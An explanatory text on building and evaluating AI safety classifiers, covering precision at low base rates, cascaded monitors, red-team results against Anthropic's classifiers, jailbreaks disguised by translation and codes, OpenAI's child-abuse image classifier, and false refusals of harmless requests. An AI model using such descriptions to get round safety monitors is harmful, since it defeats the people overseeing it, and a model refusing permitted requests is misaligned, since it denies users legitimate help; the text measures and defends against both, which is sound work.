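The self-harm detector in the earlier example had a precision of 16%, with 100 violations per million conversations. The violations that worry developers most can be far rarer. Suppose that 10 of the company's million daily conversations contain a certain severe violation, and that its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

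violations caught = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

precision = 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 out of 100 flags are wrong. With perfect recall, the classifier would catch only one more violation every two days, and precision would rise only to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to almost 9%.

A flag multiplies the odds of a violation by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. The odds were about 1 to 100,000 before the flag, so they are still only about 1 to 105 after it. For half the flags to be right, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 100,000. At 95% recall, that means about one false alarm for every 105,000 harmless conversations.

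No single classifier in this section comes close to that, but two in a row might. A slower, more careful classifier that checks the 1,010 or so flagged conversations multiplies the odds that a flag is right again. If it catches 95% of the true violations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations, about 9 violations and 10 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the final flags are right.

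| Setup | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Second stage wrongly flags 1% of what it receives | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Second stage wrongly flags 20% of what it receives | 9.0 | 200 | 4.3% |

The 1% false positive rate is optimistic for the second stage. The harmless conversations that reach it are the ones the first classifier wrongly flagged, not the recipes and spreadsheets that make up most traffic. If the second stage works in a similar way, it will wrongly flag many of them too, so it helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. At a 20% false positive rate, precision is only 4.3%.

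The second check also lowers recall, from 95% to 90% in the example. The company can recover the lost recall by lowering the first threshold. People can also do the second check. At 500 files per reviewer per day, two reviewers could handle this category, but each additional category would add its own false alarms.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Anthropic's system in several steps and had people attack each version. They counted a high-risk failure when one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

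| System | Computing cost compared with the previous generation | High-risk failures per million attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The first change was to judge requests and answers together. An answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful as a reply to a particular request, so a classifier that reads only the answer will miss it. Judging both together more than halved the failure rate but required a larger model to check the answers, which raised the cost by half.

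Cunningham and colleagues next reduced compute by adding a classifier about a third of the size, which screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% to the larger one. They set the smaller classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and the larger one's at the score that 0.1% of WildChat conversations would exceed. Together with a more efficient second-stage model, this screening cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier, without raising the failure rate.

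Finally, a probe replaced the small classifier. At each token, it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of the assistant's activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

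Such a simple detector needs careful training because its labels apply to whole exchanges, while it has to score each token. Two answers might open with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training labels that paragraph harmful in one answer and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards a useless estimate of 50%. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without a penalty, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer still incurs a large one. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

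In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of both scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. This combination did much better than either alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so the second stage could correct more of the first stage's mistakes.

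The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, without letting it block anything. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073%, so the new design explains only a small part of the drop. The two-stage system without a probe refused even less, at 0.036%, but Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals for a system that uses an eighth as much compute and had fewer failures in testing.

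Even so, if only 10 in a million conversations were violations, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million conversations, of which at most 10, or 2%, could be correct.

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions. At the previous generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four failures, and chance could sometimes reduce that to one, so the lower count may partly be luck. The results also depend on who attacks. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

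Thirty hours is a big advance on the 26 minutes that Redwood's contractors needed, but Redwood and Anthropic defined failure differently. Redwood counted a single bad sentence as a failure. Anthropic counted an attack only if it worked on at least six of eight questions, because it was concerned about someone who needs help with every step of a long process. A company that worries about a single reply to a suicidal teenager has a problem more like Redwood's.

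### From the test set to live traffic

A classifier can look excellent in offline tests, which use a fixed set of labelled examples, and still disappoint after launch. OpenAI's classifier for detecting sexual images of children is a well-documented example. In November, OpenAI (2026) published its model card, which describes how the classifier was built, how it performed and where it falls short. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first model card any developer had published for this kind of classifier. Platforms already match uploads against digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so the classifier is meant to find new ones.

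ROOST, which makes free safety software and has connected it to the classifier, notes that the model card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The main reason is that the base rate of violations differs. The single classifier that had a precision of 0.9% on the company's traffic has a precision of 99.9% at the same threshold on a test set in which half of the items are violations.

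Recall and the false-positive rate depend on what the items look like, though not on the base rate. Anthropic set the thresholds of its previous-generation system and its exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On real traffic, the previous-generation system refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. Precision would rise from 10% to about 19%, which fits OpenAI's statement that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice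 as likely to contain abuse.

With the new version, reviewers would find the same abuse while looking at about half as many images, which is a good reason to launch it. But comparing flags can't measure how much abuse both tools miss, because nobody reviews an image that neither tool flags. To choose between candidate versions, a developer needs the offline test to measure recall and the live comparison to measure precision and workload.

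Three companies that tried the classifier early measured different things, so their differing results don't contradict each other. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which is precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a share that depends partly on the company's own rules. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is recall on one kind of image.

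In the offline test, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups that OpenAI reported. An average would have hidden this gap. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that if the test set reflects reality, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement, but they also credit OpenAI for publishing the numbers, since nobody can check whether competing classifiers do any better.

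A lower threshold would catch more of these images but raise more false alarms for everyone. If the cause is a shortage of suitable training examples, collecting more of them would be a better fix. ROOST adds that performance was weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video. A platform that hosts mostly video would need to run its own test before choosing a threshold.

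OpenAI gives access only to organisations that can review flagged images and report them, so human reviewers are the second stage. Their decisions are also useful for retraining, because each flagged image they reject is a new near miss.

Missed violations are much harder to collect. In the base-rate example, the classifier misses one violation every two days, and a random sample of 100,000 unflagged conversations would contain an average of 0.05 missed violations. Reviewers will usually find more by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, and the company will also learn how many extra false alarms a lower threshold would bring.

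## Adding a category without damaging the earlier ones

The company in the running example has detectors for fraud, malware and encouragement of self-harm, and now wants to detect harassment too. It can retrain one classifier on the data for all four categories. It can fine-tune its existing classifier on harassment data mixed with some old examples, a technique called replay. Or it can leave the existing classifier unchanged and add a separate classifier, an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does) or a head (a small final layer that turns a model's activations into a score for one category). If the classifier is a guard model that takes its policy text as input with each item, the company can also edit that text.

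| Method | Cost of an addition | Risk to earlier categories | Removing the category later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on everything | A full training run | Low, though every score can shift | Retrain without it |
| Fine-tune with replay | A shorter training run | Moderate, and higher with fewer old examples | Restore the version from before the addition, which also undoes later additions |
| New head on a frozen model | A very short training run, with almost no extra computing in use | None for the old scores | Switch off the head |
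| New adapter or classifier | A training run, plus another pass over each item in use | None for the old scores | Switch it off |

Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) detects threats to AI agents, such as requests for malicious code. All its heads share one frozen language model, whose weights stay the same during training, and this model processes each item once. Raising the number of heads from 5 to 50,000 added only 9 milliseconds to a check that takes about 50. The developers also trained a head for ordinary unsafe content, which the original system wasn't built to detect. That head performed about as well as the best content moderation models.

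A head can use only what the frozen model already computes, though. SingGuard-NSFA judges one message at a time. Its activations probably contain little about whether a user has been pestering the same person for an hour, so a head for sustained harassment might do badly no matter how many examples it was trained on.

Separate classifiers avoid this problem, but running all of them on every item takes a lot of compute. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, use a router, a model that selects which of five specialist classifiers to run on a conversation. If a conversation looks safe, the router sends it to none of them. To add a new area, they train another specialist and update the router on a fifth of the data from all areas. The older specialists don't change, but updating the router can still worsen detection in an old category if it stops sending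 that category's violations to the right specialist.

Specialists helped most with agent safety, where a small specialist had an average F1 of 94.4, compared with 80.6 for a general classifier of the same size. The specialist in nonviolent misconduct did slightly worse than the general classifier. With the largest router, the whole system averaged 71.0 across all categories, compared with 70.5 for the best single classifier trained on everything. Being able to add and remove categories more easily is therefore a better reason to choose this design than accuracy.

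A developer can also adjust a group of existing classifiers without training any of them. *Aegis* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) gives each of several safety classifiers a weight and lowers it when feedback shows that the classifier was wrong. Adjusting the weights can make the group stricter or more permissive as a policy changes, but it can't add a category that none of the classifiers recognises.

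### Forgetting and how to measure it

Researchers call the general problem class-incremental learning. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) sets three requirements for a method. It must learn from a stream in which examples of different classes appear at different times. At any point, it must provide a competitive classifier for all the classes seen so far. Its computing and memory needs must stay bounded, or grow very slowly, as the number of classes rises.

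The last requirement rules out storing every example and retraining. Safety developers can often ignore this requirement, because a few hundred thousand short texts fit on a laptop. It matters more when a developer can't keep the data. *Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives privacy as one reason, which would apply to conversations a company has promised to delete.

Forgetting happens because the categories share most of a network. The shared part computes features of the text, and each category has its own weights that turn those features into a score. Training on harassment changes the features, and the fraud weights may no longer fit them, so the fraud scores drift.

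The iCaRL method, which Rebuffi and colleagues tested on images, counters this in two ways. It stores a fixed number of old examples and divides the space equally among the classes. With room for 2,000 examples, ten categories get 200 each and twenty get 100. It also records the old model's scores before an update and trains the new model to reproduce them:

loss = Σ L(y, p) over new categories + Σ L(q, p) over old categories

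Here p is the new model's score, y is the true label, q is the old model's score, and L is large when its two inputs are far apart. The second sum needs no human labels, but it preserves the old model's mistakes.

The choice of stored examples matters too. iCaRL picks a set of examples whose average features are close to the class average. A safety classifier trained this way might still catch blatant fraud but stop catching subtle cases. Some methods that Zhou and colleagues survey instead keep examples near the decision boundary.

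Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define forgetting as the best past score on a category minus the current score. Suppose the company trains one classifier on its categories in turn and measures recall after each step:

| After adding | Fraud | Malware | Self-harm | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 92% | | | |
| Malware | 94% | 95% | | |
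| Self-harm | 90% | 91% | 95% | |
| Harassment | 85% | 92% | 89% | 90% |

Forgetting after the last step is 94 − 85 = 9 points for fraud, 95 − 92 = 3 for malware and 95 − 89 = 6 for self-harm, an average of 6. Measuring fraud from its original 92% would give only 7 points, because it would leave out the 2-point gain that came when malware was added.

A method can avoid forgetting by barely learning anything new, so Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, which is the score a model trained on all the categories would get on the newest one, minus the updated model's score. If full retraining would give 94% on harassment and the updated model gets 90%, the intransigence is 4 points.

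The company should measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, because an update might lower all the fraud scores without changing their order. The old threshold would then miss more fraud, but a new threshold would fix the problem. *Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) points out that the forgetting measure can also count confusion between similar classes as forgetting. If the updated classifier labels some threats as harassment instead of violence, recall for violence falls even though the system still blocks every threat. When the test set is small, the best past score is also partly luck, so comparing against it exaggerates forgetting.

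Fine-tuning on harmless data can ruin a guard model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned IBM's Granite Guardian on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers, with no safety examples. The model had refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning and refused none afterwards. It didn't start helping with the harmful requests either, because its output had become incoherent. This is an extreme case and a poor guide to what happens when a developer adds a category, since the new data had nothing to do with detecting harm and the test had only 20 prompts.

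Mo and colleagues ran a more relevant test by fine-tuning single classifiers on five areas of harm, one after another. The classifiers got worse at naming the violated category, while the system with a router held up better. But the router's updates included examples from every area, while the single classifiers trained only on the newest one. The experiment is good evidence against leaving out old data, but it doesn't show that separate specialists beat replay.

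### Old examples with outdated labels

Replay and full retraining both reuse old labels, which people assigned before the new category existed. Suppose the company has 100,000 old examples labelled safe, and 0.5% of them are harassment under the new definition. It also has 2,000 new examples of harassment. Its training data contains 2,500 examples of harassment, and 500 of them (20%) are wrongly labelled safe.

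If the 2,000 new examples and the 500 old ones look alike, a well-trained classifier will give a typical violation a score of about 0.8 instead of nearly 1, and a lower threshold can compensate. The problem is worse if they differ. For example, if a language model wrote the new examples and real users wrote the old ones, the classifier may learn that harassment in the style of real users is safe.

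Outdated labels also make test results wrong. A test set of 20,000 old examples labeled safe would contain about 100 cases of harassment. A perfect detector would flag them all, and the company would record a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. If its limit were 0.1%, it would reject the detector.

The company can find most of the mislabelled examples without rereading all 100,000. It can train a first detector on the new violations and some freshly checked safe examples, then run it over the old data. With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the detector would flag 450 of the 500 mislabelled examples and 1,990 of the other 99,500. One reviewer reading 500 a day could check these in about five days. The 50 wrong labels that remain are the hardest cases for the detector, so training on them as safe would reinforce its tendency to miss similar violations. A large language model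 given the full written definition could look for more of them.

The new examples can be missing labels too. Someone collecting examples of harassment might not record that a message telling a classmate to kill herself also encourages self-harm. In Mo and colleagues' benchmark, 35% of unsafe examples fall into more than one category.

The same problem arises in image recognition when a picture can contain several objects. *Confidence Self-Calibration for Multi-Label Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) notes that labels for both past and future classes are missing at each step. *Rebalancing Multi-Label Class-Incremental Learning* (2024) uses the previous model to fill in old labels and the newly trained model to add new labels to stored examples. *L3A* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) also generates the missing labels, but without storing past examples.

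Labels generated this way are still guesses, so for severe categories, people should check them. A more cautious option is to treat a missing label as unknown and leave it out of the loss. The message to the classmate would then not be used to train the self-harm detector, which is better than training it to classify the message as safe.

Relabelling can take a lot of human work when the whole taxonomy changes. Mo and colleagues combined nine datasets under one list of 15 categories and had three language models label all 32,460 examples. The models disagreed on 12,327 (38%), and people had to resolve those disagreements. Adding one category should be easier because reviewers only have to answer one new question about each old example.

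### AdaptiveGuard and MOSAIC

Yang, Fu and colleagues built *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a small guard model that keeps learning after launch. It classifies users' prompts as safe or unsafe. It also measures how far a prompt's activations are from those of its training prompts, and a large distance triggers an update to an adapter.

To test it, they disguised unsafe prompts with ten kinds of jailbreak, including translation into Zulu and several codes. For each kind, they updated the model on about 50 prompts, one at a time, and tested it on 50 others. The model reached its best performance after a median of two updates and a maximum of 38. After the updates, median F1 on 954 ordinary prompts was still 85% when they updated only an adapter, compared with 80% when they updated all the model's weights.

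These results are encouraging, but each shows the effect of adding only one kind of attack, because Yang and colleagues restarted from the original model each time. They also trained one model on all ten kinds in a row, and it blocked every test prompt of each kind right after training on that kind. They didn't retest the first kind after the tenth, so this result can't show how much the model forgot about earlier attacks.

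All the update prompts were also unsafe. A model that had learned to block everything in Zulu, including harmless requests such as asking for a recipe, would get a perfect score on the Zulu attack, and the ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal the problem.

A new jailbreak is a new form of something the model already classifies as unsafe, so the test involved no new definition and no outdated labels. Continual updates may also be unnecessary for such a small model. The original training took 1.5 hours on one consumer graphics card, so a developer could retrain it on all the data after each new attack.

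*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds new categories to a system that steers an assistant's refusals rather than to a classifier. The system places a few learned vectors, called control tokens, before the user's request. These tokens make the assistant refuse requests in a chosen category, while the assistant's weights stay frozen. Leaving out a category's tokens removes that category. The five categories were addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which the developer of a children's app might want to block.

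They started with two categories and added one or two more. These are the results for the larger of two models:

| Categories | Correct refusals | Unwanted refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Initial two | 99.8% | 4.3% |
| One added | 99.4% | 2.1% |
| Two added together | 99.6% | 2.3% |
| Two added one after the other | 99.8% | 2.8% |

When Peng and colleagues added two categories one after the other, the smaller model's correct refusals stayed between 99.3% and 99.5%, while its unwanted refusals rose from 3.3% to 4.2%. Two additions are little evidence of what would happen after twenty. The test set also had only about 100 requests per category, and alcohol and horror are much easier to tell apart than harassment and hate.

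Peng and colleagues also found that tokens for different categories can interfere with one another. When they trained each category's tokens separately and then combined them, correct refusals dropped to around 50% with two categories active and 33% with three. They suggest that one category's tokens dominate while the others stop working. Training on combinations of categories largely solved the problem. Separate heads don't have it, because each produces its own score without changing another's input.

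### How false alarms add up

Even if the old detectors stay exactly as they were, a new one adds its own false alarms. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, gives the formula for the combined false-positive rate when detectors make mistakes independently:

combined rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₙ)

Here f₁ to fₙ are the false-positive rates of the individual detectors. Fourteen detectors at 0.1% each give a combined rate of 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%. Out of a million harmless conversations, they would flag about 13,900, compared with 1,000 for one detector.

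If all fourteen detectors made exactly the same mistakes, their combined false positive rate would be only 0.1%. Real detectors fall somewhere between complete overlap and independence. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested pairs of detectors that each flagged 1% of harmless requests. One pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, flagged 1.8% together, close to the 1.99% expected if their mistakes were independent. Detectors for related categories may overlap more, since a heated but harmless argument could trigger both the harassment and hate detectors.

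A rate of 0.1% is also hard to reach. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Meta's guard model Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary instructions, or 1.4%. That is the rate for a single model covering many categories. If fourteen independent detectors each had that rate, together they would flag about 18% of harmless traffic.

*CivicShield* estimates that its seven layers of protection would wrongly block 7.8% of queries if each layer could refuse on its own, which its authors consider unacceptable for a public service. They expect about 2.6% after several design changes, including one that lets a single flag raise a risk score but not cause a refusal. A router can also limit the total. If it passes only 1% of harmless conversations to the specialists, they can't wrongly flag more than 1%, however many specialists the company adds. But the specialists will never see the violations that the router misses.

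### Dividing an error budget

The company can set a limit on false alarms for the whole system and give each category a share. A limit of 0.5% divided equally among fourteen categories gives each about 0.036%. Adding a fifteenth requires raising the limit or tightening the other thresholds, so it can lower recall on the old categories without any forgetting. When *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tightened the same pair of detectors so that together they flagged 1% of harmless requests, the number of requests they missed rose from 108 to 163, out of the 344 they were meant to catch.

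Separately trained detectors don't put their scores on a common scale, so a threshold of 0.5 might give a false-positive rate of 0.02% for fraud and 1% for harassment. Using the same threshold for every detector would therefore divide the false-positive budget unfairly. The company should instead set each threshold by measuring false positives on the same large sample of harmless traffic. The lack of a common scale also complicates combining reward scores.

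Giving each category an equal share of the false alarms is simple, but another split may catch more violations. Suppose the company can accept another 500 false alarms a day. Allowing them all for malware would raise recall from 95% to 98% and catch 9 more of the 300 daily violations. Allowing them all for self-harm would raise recall from 95% to 97% and catch 2 more of the 100. The company should use them for malware unless it considers one case of encouraging self-harm more than 4.5 times as bad as one case of malware.

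It also makes sense to set separate false-alarm limits for helpline banners and refusals. Under a shared limit, mistaken banners, which do little harm, could use up the false alarms allowed for a malware detector.

### Checks before each release

The company should measure the complete updated system's recall on every earlier category, using corrected labels and the thresholds it plans to use.

It helps to run the old and new versions on the same examples and look at the ones where they differ. Suppose that among 1,000 fraud cases, the new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 10 that the old one missed. Recall has fallen by only 2 points, but if the versions were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

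The company also has to allow for the number of tests. If it checks 13 old categories and each test has a 5% chance of a false warning, the chance of at least one false warning is about 49%. Before rejecting the update, it can use fresh examples to repeat any test that gives a warning.

The company should count refusals of harmless requests across the whole system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter blocked it or the assistant refused. In a test of 100 harmless prompts, the assistant refused 8% even without any protection. The company therefore needs to compare refusals with and without the new category, or it may blame the new detector for refusals that were already happening.

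Testing whether a new category has raised the false-positive rate requires a large sample. At a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless conversations produce about 10 false alarms, and chance alone could easily make that 5 or 15. With 100,000 conversations, the expected number is about 100, which is enough to notice a substantial increase.

**Boundary cases.** A classifier can do well on test examples that resemble its training data and still make bad mistakes on harmless requests that look harmful. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) found this in classifiers with 400 million parameters, which also lost 8 to 23 points of accuracy on prompts written in capitals. For harassment, the company should test angry but legitimate complaints, victims quoting abuse, and requests for help with replying to a bully. It should also test cases near neighbouring categories, such as a threat that is part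 of a fraud, to check that the new boundary hasn't left a gap.

If an update fails any of these checks, the company can adjust the threshold or collect more examples and try again. It should keep the previous version ready even after an update passes, in case the new one does worse on live traffic.

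## Whether classifiers catch categories they were not trained on

The assistant in the running example was already producing some harassment before the company added a harassment detector. The company's separate detectors for fraud, malware and encouragement of self-harm were not trained to flag cruel messages. A single classifier trained to label messages safe or unsafe might have learned something about harm in general and flagged them anyway.

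Researchers have tested this in several ways that are easy to confuse. In a held-out category test, they remove a topic from the training data but label the remaining data using the same idea of harm. Other experiments give the classifier a written definition of a category that was not in its training data. The hardest tests apply the classifier to a field with its own rules, such as banking, where recommending a stock can be a violation even though most people would consider it harmless.

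### Removing a topic from the training data

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested LEG, a classifier with 86 million parameters, on categories held out of its training data. LEG labels a user's prompt as safe or unsafe and highlights the words that support the decision. Its training data came from WildGuardMix, a public dataset that records the topic of each unsafe prompt. Islam and Surdeanu removed every training example about four randomly chosen topics and retrained LEG.

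| Topic | F1 with the topic in training | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 0.873 | 0.622 |
| Disinformation | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 0.899 | 0.889 |
| Violence and physical harm | 0.987 | 1.000 |

Three of the four scores hardly changed, but the copyright score dropped. If each topic's test set contains only unsafe prompts, precision is always 100%, and the copyright F1 scores correspond to an even larger drop in recall, from about 77% to 45%.

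Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learned general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising the vocabulary of each topic. The results fit equally well with another explanation, that LEG may have relied on similarities between the removed topics and those that stayed in the training data. Disinformation is similar to harm caused by spreading misinformation, and fraud is similar to cyberattacks, both of which stayed in. Copyright has no close match among the remaining topics, and a request for the full text of a novel doesn't resemble a request to hurt somebody. Removing a whole family of related topics at once would help show which explanation is right.

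The test is also easier than real use. Islam and Surdeanu deleted the examples from LEG's training data. A developer who hasn't thought of copyright probably already has such requests in the training data, labelled safe, like the old harassment examples in the previous section. A more realistic test would keep the examples but label them safe.

Everything except the topic also stayed the same, including the prompt sources and labelling rules. Changing the dataset lowered performance much more. The same version of LEG, trained on all of WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 0.87 on that dataset's test prompts and 0.55 on ToxicChat, which contains real requests to a chatbot. Part of the drop is because ToxicChat is harder, since LEG reached only 0.69 on it even after training on it.

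A classifier could also do well on unfamiliar topics by flagging anything that sounds alarming. The fully trained LEG wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Islam and Surdeanu didn't run this check on the version trained without the four topics, so that version's good scores may have come with more false alarms.

Even partial protection against unlisted failures is worth having. The earlier coverage calculation assumed that the classifiers catch nothing outside the taxonomy. In that example, the assistant produces 100 unlisted failures a day and the classifiers screen 80 of them. If they caught 45% of those 80, the system would stop another 36 failures a day, and its overall catch rate would rise from 68% to 72%. A company with only separate single-category detectors shouldn't expect this gain.

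### Supplying a definition instead of training data

Once someone has identified a failure, the company can write a definition and try it the same day with a classifier that reads policy text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, when a developer has too few examples to train a classifier, and when good labels matter more than speed. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced teen safety policies that developers can use this way.

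OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right for every policy. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard was correct on 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking.

The score understates how accurately the model judges each policy. If it judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent mistakes, it would get all ten right for about 46% of texts. With five policies, it would need only 86% accuracy on each for the same score. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. It also doesn't say whether the model was trained on them, so the result is better evidence that the model can apply written rules than that it can handle new ones.

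OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every item also takes a lot of time and compute, so OpenAI's internal version checks only the content that smaller, faster classifiers select. These classifiers haven't been trained on a new category, so they may not pass on its violations, and the reasoning model would then never apply the new definition to them. To find out how many violations it misses this way, OpenAI would have to send a random sample of traffic straight to the reasoning model.

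NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* describes a smaller model that also accepts a developer's own policy. In one example, the policy forbids investment advice, a user asks about buying Bitcoin, and the assistant recommends putting half of the user's portfolio into it. The classifier has to judge both messages under that policy. The model can answer immediately or reason first, and NVIDIA recommends reasoning for complex or unfamiliar policies. The written definition doesn't fully replace training examples. NVIDIA warns that performance may fall on very specific policies and that the model may miss harms that were poorly represented in its training data.

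A classifier that takes category names as input may still fail on categories it was not trained on. *GLiGuard* puts a marker before each label in its input and processes the labels together with the text. One small network then turns the activations at each marker into a score. The design doesn't fix the number of labels, so a developer could add a new label such as "gambling" and get a score for it. But *GLiGuard* claims only that users can combine the tasks and labels the model already supports, and it leaves testing on other moderation schemes to future work, so the score for "gambling" may mean very little.

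Training a classifier on written policies helps most with similar policies. *UniGuard* (2026) added examples with written policies to the training data of a guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model's score on a benchmark from the same source as those policies rose from 64.78 to 70.26, while its scores on two other benchmarks barely improved.

### Describing new kinds of image in words

Definitions are especially useful for images, because a developer may be unable to collect examples of a harmful category, or may not want staff to look at them. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that can take on a new category from text alone. The developer supplies a definition and a few written examples, each describing an imagined image and giving the correct verdict. The classifier relies on what its underlying model has already learned about how such images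 look.

Xu and colleagues tested eight categories outside the training list: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. Given a definition and four written examples, the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as general models such as GPT-4o and much better than two other specialised image guards, which continued to apply only their original categories.

However, most of these categories weren't entirely new. The training list included violence, disasters, and a category for weapons and substance abuse, so the classifier had probably seen guns, drugs and fires under other labels. Gambling and cults are better tests of whether it can catch something new. For the other categories, the experiment mainly shows that the classifier can apply a new definition to familiar content, which is still useful when a policy changes.

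Model size made a large difference. The 2-billion-parameter version kept sorting images into its trained categories even when the prompt defined different ones. The larger version improved with detailed examples, but it performed best with four and got worse with more. Xu and colleagues trained on six kinds of question about each image because they found that repeating a single question made a model lose its ability to follow policies.

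### Moving to a domain with its own rules

*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough test of rules that classifiers were not trained on. Most of the team worked at Bloomberg, and their main test set covers financial services, with 2,333 prompts and eight categories, including misconduct, lack of impartiality and disclosure of confidential information. The paper compares five guard models with the general-purpose models they were built from. Each model's prompt included the definitions of the financial categories.

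| Guard model | Guard, Aegis 2.0 | Guard, financial | General model, Aegis 2.0 | General model, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

All figures are F1 scores for deciding whether a prompt is safe. Liu and colleagues treat the categories in Aegis 2.0 as familiar because they largely match the ones developers train guard models on. The match is loose for ShieldGemma, which was trained on only four types of harm.

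Llama-Guard-3-8B fell from 0.77 to 0.65. The general model fell only from 0.83 to 0.81 on the same prompts, so a harder test set can't explain much of the guard's drop. The general model beat the guard on financial risks in four of the five pairs. The exception is the smallest pair, where the general model caught 98% of the violations but flagged nearly everything, and 62% of its flags were wrong.

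A badly placed threshold can't explain the whole gap either. On Aegis 2.0, Llama-Guard-3-8B had higher precision than its general model (93% against 77%) and lower recall (66% against 90%), a trade-off that a stricter threshold could explain. On financial risks, its recall was also lower (55% against 83%), but with almost no gain in precision (80% against 79%). The threshold may matter more for ShieldGemma-2B. All its financial flags were correct, but it caught only 48% of violations, so a lower threshold might catch more.

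Granite Guardian lost very little. Its training data covered an unusually wide range of risks, from social bias to unsupported claims about a source document, which may have kept it from learning only a short list of categories. It also checks one category at a time, but that can't be the whole reason, because ShieldGemma does too.

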